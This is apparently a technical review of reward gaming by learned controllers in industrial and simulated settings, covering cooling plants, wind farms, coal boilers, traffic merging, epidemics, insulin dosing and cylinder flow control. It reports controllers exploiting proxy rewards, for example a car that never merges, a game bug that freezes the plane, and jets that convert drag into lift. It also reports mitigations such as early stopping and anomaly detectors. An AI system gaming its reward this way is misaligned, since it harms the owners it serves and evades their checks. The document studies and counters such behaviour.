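Suppose three machines share a cooling load. The temperature depends on u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which the controller must hold fixed. Energy use is 3u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃, and the reward is the negative of energy use. No sensor measures the harm to the machines, which is u₂ + 4u₃. The owner considers a unit of harm as bad as 0.75 units of energy.

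With three actuators and one fixed reading, there are two free directions. The table shows some moves that keep the temperature constant.

| Move | Energy | Harm | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit from u₁ to u₂ | −1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| One unit from u₁ to u₃ | −2 | +4 | −1.00 |
| One unit from u₂ to u₃ | −1 | +3 | −1.25 |
| Two units out of u₂, one each to u₁ and u₃ | 0 | +2 | −1.50 |

Shifting load from u₁ to u₂ is a real saving. Shifting it from u₁ to u₃ is reward gaming, and the controller selects this shift because it saves twice as much energy. The last row shows drift, where metered energy stays the same while the owner loses 1.5. The reverse move would gain the owner 1.5, but it would not change the reward either.

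Without the third actuator, the controller could only shift load between u₁ and u₂, which would give the owner a true gain of 0.25. Adding the third doubles the measured saving but turns that gain into a true loss of 1. Gaming is still possible with fewer actuators. A plant with only actuators 1 and 3 has a single free direction, and its controller would game along it. More actuators give the controller more room, but whether using that room does harm depends on the coefficients.

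### What the third actuator is good for

If the owner also installs a sensor for harm and requires its reading to stay fixed, the controller has to satisfy both u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0 and u₂ + 4u₃ = 0. One free direction remains, which is to lower u₁ by 0.75, raise u₂ by 1 and lower u₃ by 0.25. This saves 0.5 units of energy with no additional harm, so the owner really gains 0.5. With only actuators 1 and 2, the controller couldn't change either one without violating these requirements, so it couldn't save any energy.

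The owner could instead include harm in the reward, at its weight of 0.75. The total penalty for a unit of cooling is then 3 from the first machine, 2.75 from the second and 4 from the third, so the controller moves load to the second machine. When the reward matches the true objective, adding an actuator can't lower the best achievable result, because the controller can always leave it unused.

The risk therefore comes from having more actuators than measurements used in the reward and constraints, not from actuators as such. But adding constraints until the numbers match is a poor solution, because a controller that has to hold as many independent readings fixed as it has actuators can only copy the old settings.

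### Wind turbines and a coal boiler

A simulated wind farm is an example of push with only three actuators. A turbine leaves a slow, turbulent wake that reduces the power of any turbine standing in it. Turning the upstream turbine slightly away from the wind reduces its own power but steers the wake aside. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for each of three turbines in a row, with the farm's total power as the shared reward. The farm produced more power with these controllers than with a standard controller that treats each turbine separately. But the estimated fatigue load on the middle turbine's blades rose, while the load on the front turbine's blades fell. Whether the owner lost overall depends on how much the extra fatigue costs, which the simulation doesn't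 estimate.

Åstrand and colleagues then added a penalty for exceeding the standard controller's highest load by more than 10%, 20% or 30%. The 20% and 30% limits reduced the extra load but also reduced power. The controller with the 10% limit exceeded it in a test with unfamiliar turbulence, and also produced more power than the one with the 20% limit. Each limit had only one simulated run, so the ranking could easily change. A neural network also estimated the loads from ten-minute averages, which may miss the effect of turning a turbine back and forth quickly.

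Coal-fired power stations have far more to adjust. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a learned controller for boilers with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, including the air valves at 20 to 48 injection points. They merged sensors that monitor similar conditions and controls that work the same way, which left 100 to 170 inputs and 30 to 50 actions.

A boiler can leave room for gaming even though it has many more sensors than actuators, because a reading restricts the controller only if the reward or a constraint uses it. The boiler's reward combines combustion efficiency, with a weight of 0.8, and lower nitrogen oxide emissions, with a weight of 0.2. Constraints cover quantities such as load, internal pressure and temperature. If the reward and constraints fixed ten independent readings, a controller with 40 actions could still vary them in 30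 independent directions. The sensors also don't measure some conditions in the hottest parts of the boiler.

Zhan and colleagues tested the system at working power stations, where operators carried out its recommendations by hand. Efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points in tests of one to two hours. These figures are the largest gains over each test's starting value, so ordinary fluctuation probably accounts for part of them. Unburnt carbon in the ash and exhaust gas temperature also fell in several tests, which supports the claim of better combustion. Neither measures a separate goal such as the life of the boiler's tubes, and two hours would be too short to see a change in tube life.

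### Do goals multiply with equipment?

In the count above, each new actuator adds one free direction. Wang and Huang argue for something faster. Their Proposition 2 is about software agents, which are programs built on language models that can use tools such as a search engine. They assume that an agent with T tools has at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality. The T stands for one dimension per tool, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. The rest counts pairs of tools, because the output of one may be unsuitable as input to another. The constant α, which must be greater than zero, is the fraction of pairs that interact.

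Evaluating each dimension takes at least some fixed amount of work. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers must fall towards zero as T grows. Wang and Huang expect budgets to normally grow this slowly, because connecting a new tool takes a fixed amount of work, while testing it against every existing tool takes more work each time. If all pairs interact, 12 tools give 78 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A budget for three dimensions per tool would cover 46% of the dimensions for 12 tools and 6% for 100 tools.

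That part of the proof is sound. Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but the proposition they rely on, Proposition 1, doesn't establish this. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, λ is ½, and the reward gives the covered dimensions their true weights. The owner then loses 5.7% of the ideal total when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, but only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. With so little covered, the agent mostly follows the part of the owner's objective that it has absorbed.

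When λ is 1 and K of a plant controller's N dimensions are covered, the owner gets √(K/N) of the ideal total. If one dimension in a hundred is covered, the owner gets a tenth of the ideal. If one accepts the assumption of a fixed effort budget, this conclusion fits a plant controller better than the agents Wang and Huang had in mind.

Their assumption about pairs fits a plant less well. Equipment does interact, as chillers and pumps do through the water temperature. But Li (2006), in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, analysed 113 data sets from published experiments that varied several factors at once. The study examined regularities that engineers had already noticed, including sparsity, the tendency for only a few of the possible effects to matter, and hierarchy, the tendency for single factors to matter more than combinations. These experiments were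 not specifically about plant control, but they are a reason to expect a small α.

A small α only delays Wang and Huang's result. The result can be avoided only if the number of interacting pairs grows more slowly than T², which is plausible where equipment affects only its neighbours. If 100 heaters stand in a line and each affects only the next, there are 99 interacting pairs instead of 4,950. Evaluating one dimension per heater would cover about half of all the dimensions, however long the line. Chillers that feed a common pipe are closer to the assumption of T² growth, because each can affect all the others.

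Even so, most interactions in a plant don't give the owner a new goal. If a chiller and a pump together use more power than expected, the energy meter records it. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection, that one overall score could cover every interaction, by noting that a single score can steer an agent in only one direction and leaves the others uncontrolled. This is the same point as the one about drift, and it doesn't make the energy meter a bad measure of energy. A new pump adds its own wear and new ways to affect things the owner already cared about, so the list of goals probably grows roughly in proportion to the equipment.

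Wang and Huang propose a test that gives the same model larger sets of tools and measures quality on dimensions the evaluation leaves out. Work on choosing actuators for flow control comes close to this test, but its result was the opposite of what we would expect if more actuators left more room for gaming.

### Removing actuators

In *Reinforcement-learning-based actuator selection method for active flow control*, Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2022) trained a controller with a full set of actuators and then removed them one by one. Before each removal, their algorithm used trial runs to estimate how much reward the controller would earn with each remaining actuator switched off. It selected the actuator whose loss would reduce the reward least, faded it out over 200 rounds of training and let the controller adapt before the next removal.

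Paris and colleagues first tried removing actuators one at a time on a one-dimensional equation that describes unstable flame fronts, starting with eight actuators to steady it. Removing three barely affected performance, which then declined steadily as the number fell from five to one. The simulation took so little computation that they could also train controllers for all 255 possible layouts. Two well-spaced actuators seemed to be enough to control the equation. But the best layout of a given size was not always part of the best layout with one more actuator, so removing actuators one at a time can miss it.

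The other case was a simulated wing section at a steep angle to the air, with ten small jets on its upper surface. The reward penalised fluctuations in lift and drag and, to a small extent, use of the jets. Average lift and drag were measured but left out of the reward. As the number of jets went from ten to four, the fluctuations stayed roughly constant, but average lift fell and average drag rose. With fewer than four jets, the fluctuations also grew substantially.

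So removing six of the controller's ten actuators reduced the reward only slightly, but noticeably worsened quantities the reward didn't include. More actuators were better for those quantities, contrary to what Wang and Huang would predict, probably because the suction that steadies the flow also keeps it attached to the wing, which improves lift and drag. This comparison isn't a clean test of the prediction, because the algorithm chose which jets to remove and the controllers with fewer jets had also trained for longer.

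The choice of jets matters because the algorithm ranks them by their contribution to the reward. In the three-machine plant, a controller trained to save energy would put as much load as possible on the third machine. If that machine could carry the whole load, the algorithm would remove the other two and keep only the most harmful one. An owner who removes actuators as a precaution needs to rank them by something other than the proxy reward.

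The method also takes a lot of computing time, because every candidate for removal needs its own trial runs. The wing study took about 645,000 processor-hours for 30 training cases.

### Restricting the settings

Designers can also keep every actuator but limit what the controller may do with it. In the factory heating network, each unit takes an on/off command and a continuous setpoint. Lademann and colleagues describe a controller that instead chooses among three options per unit. The two combined heat and power units and the boiler can be off or run at one of two preset temperatures, and the heat store can discharge, idle or charge, which makes 81 combinations. Once started, a combined heat and power unit must also run for at least three hours.

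Part of this simplification loses nothing, because the setpoint of a machine that is switched off has no effect. But Lademann and colleagues say that the preset levels, while making operation more stable, limit how much the controller can optimise and may exclude the best solution. They don't quantify the loss. The restricted controller still behaved unconventionally, often switching the store between charging and discharging and never running the second heat and power unit.

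Preset levels prevent gaming only if they exclude the harmful combinations. Suppose each machine in the three-machine plant can run at 0, 1 or 2, the temperature requires a total of 3, and the old rules use (1, 1, 1). The option that uses the least energy is (0, 1, 2), which saves 2 units of energy but leaves the owner worse off by 1 overall. A controller that could choose any value from 0 to 2 would pick the same settings, so the coarse steps make no difference here. Removing level 2 would leave only (1, 1, 1), which would prevent the gaming but also eliminate the energy saving. Coarseness can matter in other systems. Pan and colleagues found in simulations that finer control over actions can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

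Some restrictions substitute for a missing measurement. *WFCRL* (2025), a benchmark for wind farm control, uses two simulators, one of which doesn't estimate the loads on the turbines. The benchmark therefore limits the time each turbine spends turning, to protect its working life. With the other simulator, it can penalise the estimated bending of the blades.

The boiler controller has a looser restriction. During training, Zhan and colleagues reduced the reward for simulated actions that were unlike anything in the operators' records. They did this because their simulator was unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, but the penalty also discourages the controller from using combinations that nobody has tried. It does not protect against a harmful combination that the operators used often.

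## Simulated benchmarks in which the true objective is known

In a simulated benchmark, the experimenter defines both a proxy reward and the true reward, trains a controller on the proxy alone, and scores it on both. Repeating this with more training or a larger network shows whether the true score falls as the proxy score rises.

The theorems leave open whether ordinary training, which usually stops well short of complete optimisation, finds the harmful policies at all. These experiments can test whether it does, and when. They can't show how often real proxies are this bad, because the experimenter chose the gap between the two rewards, often in order to study gaming. The experimenter also chose what to call the true reward, and an owner might disagree with that choice.

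### Nine proxies in four simulations

The first systematic study of this kind was by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations:

- highway traffic with a few self-driving cars;
- an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas, in which the controller tightens or loosens social distancing each day;
- insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes;
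- Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

The nine proxies fall into three kinds. *Misweighting* means the proxy has the right components but the wrong weights. An *ontological* error means the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. An error of *scope* means the proxy covers only part of the system, such as the highways but not the local streets. The last column shows what happened to the true reward as the neural networks grew.

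| Simulation | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
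| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalises movement too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of money | Ontological | Yes |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and the other errors did harm in four of five. Nine hand-picked proxies can't establish a rate, but the difference makes sense because a penalty that is too small still discourages the behaviour a little, unlike a missing one.

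Gaming also occurred where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across 30 simulated runs. Only the proxy based on average speed was negatively correlated with its true reward.

### A car that never merges

In one traffic benchmark, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned controller sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars, and it observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars immediately ahead and behind. The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

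Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed went up because the highway cars no longer had to make room. But the average commute became much longer because the stopped car's passengers were not moving.

Suppose, for illustration, that all the cars travel at 20 metres per second if the ramp car merges, and that the highway cars travel at 22 if it stops. With 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, the average speed is 20 if the ramp car merges and 440/21, or about 20.95, if it stops. At these speeds, stopping scores better whenever there are more than ten highway cars for each stopped car. On a quieter road, merging scores better by the same proxy, so an engineer who tested the proxy there would have found nothing wrong.

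At a certain network size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. A trend line through the smaller networks' results would not have predicted it. One of the researchers could clearly label 23 of the merging controllers as acceptable or problematic, and labeled 7 of them problematic.

Pan and colleagues tested whether an owner could notice the change without knowing the true reward. They compared each controller's actions with those of a small, trusted one, treating a large difference as a warning sign. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. On the merging task, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The third reached 88% on the epidemic task, but only 57% when the proxy counted speed near the merge.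 A controller can differ from the trusted one because it is better, so this approach probably has a limit however good the detector is.

### Longer training, finer control and better sensors

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. They also tested three other ways of making a controller more capable, each in one simulation.

In Riverraid, agents trained for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with this kind of proxy, so a "No" in the table doesn't mean the proxy is safe.

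In the traffic simulation, rounding the controller's accelerations to finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, testing a larger share of people gave the controller a better picture of the infection. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

These last two results look more like drift than push. Neither change adds an actuator, so the number of free directions stays the same. But each change apparently gave the controller new ways to reach a similar score, and the ones it found were worse for everything else. This suggests that plant owners should recheck comfort and wear after upgrading valves or sensors, even if the energy figures haven't changed.

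In Riverraid, some controllers also exploited a bug that had nothing to do with the choice of reward. The bug froze the plane at the start of the level, where it collected reward for surviving without shooting. On real equipment, a controller that relied on a simulator's bug would lose the proxy reward as well, so this would be a transfer failure.

### Choosing what counts as true

The insulin case shows how much depends on the experimenter's choice of proxy and true reward. Every five minutes, the controller reads the patient's glucose level and chooses an insulin dose. The proxy is a medical measure of risk. The true reward is the expected financial cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency visits.

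Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

Pan and colleagues describe this as the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, and for that patient the loss is real. A patient who would pay a good deal to avoid a dangerous episode would call the same result an improvement. The epidemic case has a similar weakness. The larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The loss is the political damage from acting before the public sees signs of illness, and its size depends on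 the experimenter's formula. The merging result is easier to accept, since few people would approve of a car that never leaves the ramp.

### How often the true reward turns down

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested it on random rewards, which reduces concern about hand-picked proxies.

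Researchers generated many small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random and treated the first as true. They mixed the second into the first in increasing amounts to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then trained controllers on each proxy under increasing *optimisation pressure*. At low pressure, a controller acts almost at random, and at full pressure it maximises the proxy.

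Their measure is the *normalised drop height*. They rescale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop height is the highest true score at any pressure minus the true score at full pressure. If the true score peaks at 0.8 and falls to 0.6 at full pressure, the drop height is 0.2.

The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This rate doesn't estimate how often a plant's proxy would fail, because it depends on the mixture of proxies, and engineers don't draw rewards at random. It also counts every drop from the peak, however small. A controller whose true reward drops from 0.8 to 0.6 can still be far better than the rules it replaced, and that wouldn't be reward gaming in the sense used here.

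Drops were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when the controller gave little weight to later rewards.

### The geometry of the downturn

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop using the space of visit counts, in which each reward is a direction. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Training roughly follows the path that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this path runs in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart.

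Then the path reaches a face and can't go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face. This still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The same can happen each time the path turns at a new face.

In a two-dimensional example, the proxy is x + 2y and the true reward is x − 0.3y, with x at most 1 and y at most 4.

| Point on the path | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
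| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit on x, (1, 2) | 5 | 0.4 |
| End, (1, 4) | 9 | −0.2 |

On the first leg, the gain from x outweighs the harm from y. On the second leg, x can't rise any more, so the harm from y continues with no further gain to offset it.

### Stopping early and what it costs

The same geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. The owner needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

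(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the space of possible visit counts. In the example, ‖R‖ is √5, or 2.24, and the angle is about 80°, so the threshold is 2.20. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains 2.00. The rule therefore stops at (1, 2), where the true reward is highest.

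In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it guards against a drop in any true reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have continued to rise. If the true reward in the example had been x + 0.3y, which is also within 80° of the proxy, stopping at (1, 2) would have given 1.6 instead of the 2.2 available at the end, a loss of 27%.

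Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. Finding θ is difficult for a plant owner. If the chosen bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires someone who can judge wear. Visit counts are also hard to estimate for a system with many states.

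### Rewards from a faulty sensor

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) studies proxies that are accurate most of the time but become wrong when the controller disturbs a sensor. Its experiments use modified versions of three standard simulated robots, whose controllers set continuous forces at the joints much as a plant controller sets valves.

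One of them, Ant, has four legs. Its normal reward increases with forward speed and a healthy posture, and decreases with effort and hard contact with the ground. Opryshko and colleagues added a fault based on motion sensors that overload when a robot's feet hit the ground hard. Whenever the contact force exceeded 400 and the speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units, the reward increased by ten times the contact force. The true performance score leaves out this bonus.

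With TD3, a standard training algorithm, the controller that received the bonus had lower true performance than one trained without it. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking hard impacts leads to unstable movement. The other two robots had similar traps. An arm could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. A running robot could earn a bonus by lowering its front end until its speed sensor failed.

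Their remedy, Modification-Considering Value Learning, checks suspicious experience before the controller learns from it:

1. A learned model predicts the reward for each step. If the actual reward is close to the prediction, the program keeps the experience.
2. If not, the program makes two copies of the controller and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
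3. It runs both copies and scores them using the reward model and an estimate of later rewards, both held fixed.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The reward model starts from data that contain no exploits. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely trigger the faults.

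Across ten training runs per robot, this method raised true performance to about that of controllers trained on the true reward. Training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long. The robots' test runs in step 3 also used the simulator itself, while a plant would need a model good enough to rank the two copies correctly.

A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after training it on the initial data, then trained the controller on its predictions with no further checks. The controller did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. For these robots, most of the benefit seems to have come from clean initial data. In one run with Ant, however, the controller exploited the frozen model's errors so heavily that its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

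Neither method helps when the reward omits part of the true objective. If the reward does not depend on compressor starts, a policy with many starts earns exactly the reward that the model predicts, so step 1 accepts it. The method's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It states that keeping an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the scores. If the scores omit wear, ε must be large enough to cover any effect that wear could have on the true return.

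### The Industrial Benchmark

None of these simulations resembles a plant very closely. Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich developed the Industrial Benchmark, which comes closer. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a fictional machine meant to be as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine.

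The controller adjusts three settings, velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. The machine is also affected by an outside load, called the setpoint, which the controller can't change. The reward is minus consumption minus three times fatigue. Penalties appear after a delay, and the readings are noisy and cover only 6 of the 20 variables that describe the machine's condition.

The state is therefore only partly observed, but the objective is fully observed. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016), who first described the benchmark in *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"*, assume that the reward is known and that every variable in it is observable, which they say was true of the real tasks behind the benchmark. They add that engineers sometimes had to adjust the reward in those tasks to express what they wanted, a problem the benchmark leaves out. A high score on it is no evidence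 that a controller would limit a machine's fatigue if that fatigue were not measured.

The benchmark's formulas do make it easy to work out what would happen in that case. Before delays, noise and the effect of shift, the operating cost is exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100), where p is the load, v is velocity and g is gain. Basic fatigue is 30,000/(5v + 100) − 0.01g², or zero if that is negative. Random effects can only amplify it. At a load of 100:

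| Velocity and gain | Operating cost | Basic fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, the usual start | 190.6 | 60.7 | 251.3 |
| 38 and 40 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 179.3 |
| 0 and 0 | 7.4 | 300.0 | 307.4 |

The second row is close to the settings of the best controller that *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (Hein, Udluft and colleagues, 2017) reports for this load. The third row gives the settings a controller would reach if its reward counted only operating cost. Measured operating cost would fall by 96%, but the owner would be worse off than if the controller had never changed the machine's settings.

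The standard reward may itself be incomplete. The best known policy moves shift up and down in a 24-step cycle, and *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023) adds a penalty for the stress that such changes would cause. An experimenter could use the benchmark to test for gaming by leaving this penalty out of training and using it only for scoring.

### Inaction and violent switching

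In September 2026, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues at the manufacturing-software company Liveline Technologies criticised the benchmark's standard reward for a different reason. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they conclude that it encourages inaction because it contains only penalties. They add that a reward based only on the distance from a target encourages "bang-bang" control, or violent switching between extremes, because effort isn't penalised. They cite earlier literature for both points and don't show a controller trained under either reward.

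The first point is wrong if taken literally. At a load of 100, leaving the steerings alone costs far more than moving velocity to 38 and gain to 40, and the best policy never stops adjusting shift. But Gu and colleagues treat the setpoint as a target for velocity, whereas the benchmark's designers treat it as a load. With a setpoint of 70 and a gain of 40, operating cost and basic fatigue add up to 232 at a velocity of 70, but only 138 at a velocity of 38. If an owner wants a velocity of 70, the standard reward doesn't include that goal, so the controller will move velocity away from 70 to reduce operating cost and fatigue.

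Their replacement reward is −[(error/10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × fatigue]. An error of 10 lowers it as much as 200 units of consumption. One of the three algorithms they tried still switched violently under this reward, so a better reward doesn't always stop switching. They attribute that algorithm's switching to its tendency to overestimate the value of extreme actions.

TD3 did better in its successful runs, but others failed badly, including one that drove velocity to 100 and kept it there. The successful runs pushed gain down and shift up. Gu and colleagues then fixed gain at a low value and shift at a high one, and let an ordinary PID loop control velocity. This scored −203, about the same as the best TD3 run, while a PID loop with gain and shift left alone scored −292.

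The new reward weights fatigue and consumption equally, whereas the 2017 version gives fatigue three times the weight. This matters for the settings that TD3 found. With velocity and load both at 70, lowering gain from 50 to 0 cuts the operating cost from 233 to 67 but raises basic fatigue from 42 to 67. That is a good trade unless a unit of basic fatigue is worse for the owner than about 6.6 units of operating cost.

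## Flow-control simulations: less drag at the price of lift

Fluid mechanics researchers wanted learned controllers to reduce the drag on a cylinder, and found that a controller rewarded only for low drag also produced a large sideways force. Nobody had designed the reward to go wrong, so the case is better evidence that ordinary engineering choices can lead to reward gaming than a purpose-built benchmark would be.

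### A cylinder with two jets

Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues introduced the task in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies* (2018). In their simulation, fluid flows along a two-dimensional channel past a round cylinder. *Drag* is the force on the cylinder along the flow, and *lift* is the force at right angles to the flow. Researchers usually give both as unitless coefficients. The *Reynolds number*, Re, is the flow speed times the cylinder's diameter, divided by the fluid's viscosity, and flows with a higher Re tend to be more chaotic. The first experiments used Re = 100.

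At this Re, vortices break away from the top and bottom of the cylinder in turn. This vortex shedding makes the lift coefficient swing between about −1 and 1. It also adds to the drag coefficient, which averages about 3.2.

The actuators are two small jets, one at the top of the cylinder and one at the bottom. One jet sucks in as much fluid as the other blows out, so the controller sets a single number. It reads velocity or pressure from 151 probes in the flow and updates the jets about ten times per shedding cycle. The researchers hoped it would time the jets to weaken the vortices.

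The reward in most of this work has the form

r = C₀ − ⟨C_D⟩ − w·|⟨C_L⟩|,

where C_D and C_L are the drag and lift coefficients, C₀ is the drag coefficient without control, and the angle brackets are averages over a short period. The constant C₀ has no effect on which policy scores best. The weight w sets the penalty for lift. If w is zero, the objective is only partly observed, however many probes there are in the flow.

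### Blowing to one side

Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategies of Flow Control Through a Multi-Environment Approach*, report that without the penalty, the controller eventually blows at full strength in one direction and never stops. This reduces drag but creates a large lift, and they call it "cheating".

Steady one-sided blowing bends the wake, the disturbed flow behind the cylinder. The fluid then moves faster past one side of the cylinder than the other, which pushes the cylinder sideways. Rabault and Kuhnle describe this as converting some of the drag into lift.

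Without the penalty, Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues found drag reductions of up to about 18%, compared with about 8% when they included it. They also simulated the flow without vortex shedding and got a drag coefficient of 2.93 instead of 3.205, so stopping the shedding completely would reduce drag by only 8.6%. More than half of the 18% reduction must therefore have come from something else.

Penalising lift removed the one-sided blowing. Rabault and Kuhnle illustrate the difference with pictures of the flow, but they allowed the unpenalised controller stronger jets to make the effect easier to see. The pictures therefore don't show how large the lift would be at the normal limit.

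Extra actuators can give a controller more room for gaming, but they weren't necessary here, since this controller had only one number to adjust.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

A rough model shows why the weight matters. Let b be the strength of steady one-sided blowing, as a fraction of the maximum. The channel is nearly symmetric, so blowing upwards should save about as much drag as blowing downwards. The simplest assumption consistent with this is that the saving grows with b², while lift grows in proportion to b. Suppose full-strength blowing lowers the drag coefficient by an extra 0.32, the difference between an 8% and an 18% reduction, and produces a lift coefficient of 2 (an invented figure). The table shows the change in reward compared with no steady blowing.

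| Blowing strength b | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 0.75 | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| 1.00 | +0.32 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

Without a penalty, every increase in b raises the reward, so the controller ends up at full strength. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a little one-sided blowing lowers the reward but a lot raises it. Training that changes the policy in small steps might never reach the strengths that raise the reward, while training that explores more widely could. With a weight of 0.2, one-sided blowing doesn't raise the reward at any strength the jets can reach, but it would if they could blow more than 1.25 times as hard.

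*Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning to Active Flow Control in Turbulent Conditions* (Ren, Rabault and Tang, 2020) compares weights of 0.2 and 1 at Re 100. In the two runs shown with the smaller weight, one jet kept blowing while the other kept sucking, which pushed the cylinder sideways, and drag fell by 7.63% and 7.47%. In the run with the larger weight, lift fluctuated around zero and drag fell by 7.13%. On these figures, removing the sideways force lessened the drag reduction by at most half a percentage point, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

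Later researchers haven't settled on a weight. *DRLinFluids* (2022), a software platform for such experiments, uses 0.1 to keep the drag and lift terms similar in size, so that training doesn't concentrate on drag alone. *State-augmented deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around an elliptical cylinder* (2026) also uses 0.1. *Active Control of Flow Over Rotating Cylinder by Multiple Jets* (Dobakhti and Ghazanfarian, 2024) uses 0.2 with up to six jets. The benchmark in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) uses 1, following Ren and colleagues.

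All these groups penalise lift, but that doesn't independently confirm the original finding. *Deep reinforcement learning for flow control exploits different physics* (2022), for example, cites Rabault and Kuhnle to justify its penalty.

The same weight on the lift penalty can also have different effects, depending on how the penalty is calculated. Dobakhti and Ghazanfarian average lift over a whole shedding cycle before taking its absolute value. Upward and downward swings then cancel, so the penalty discourages steady lift but not oscillation. Ren and colleagues take the absolute value first, which penalises both.

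Some researchers leave lift out of the reward. *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders* (2023) penalises a controller with eight actuators for drag and for strong jets. The jet penalty probably discourages full-strength blowing, but only because such blowing uses energy. The controller still receives lift as a sensor reading, so lift could serve as a held-out measurement.

A controller may still produce some lift even when its reward penalises lift. *Active flow control for three-dimensional cylinders through deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a controller at Re 400 that greatly reduced drag but produced a steady lift. The reward stayed close to zero, apparently because the lift penalty offset the gain from lower drag. If so, this wasn't reward gaming, because the proxy reward didn't rise.

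An aircraft wing needs lift. *Shocks Under Control* (2025) describes attempts to reduce the drag on a wing section near the speed of sound while keeping its lift stable. The researchers tried two sets of reward weights and found the task difficult, because changing the shock waves to reduce drag also changes the lift. Adjusting the weights can change the compromise between drag and lift, but it can't remove the physical link between them.

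### The jet position with the best drag figure

Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for five positions of the jet pair, at Reynolds numbers (Re) from 100 to 400. They measure each position as an angle from the downstream direction, so the usual position at the top and bottom is 90°. At Re 100 the position hardly mattered. Every controller reduced drag by 8% and almost completely stopped the lift from fluctuating. At Re 400 the results varied widely with position.

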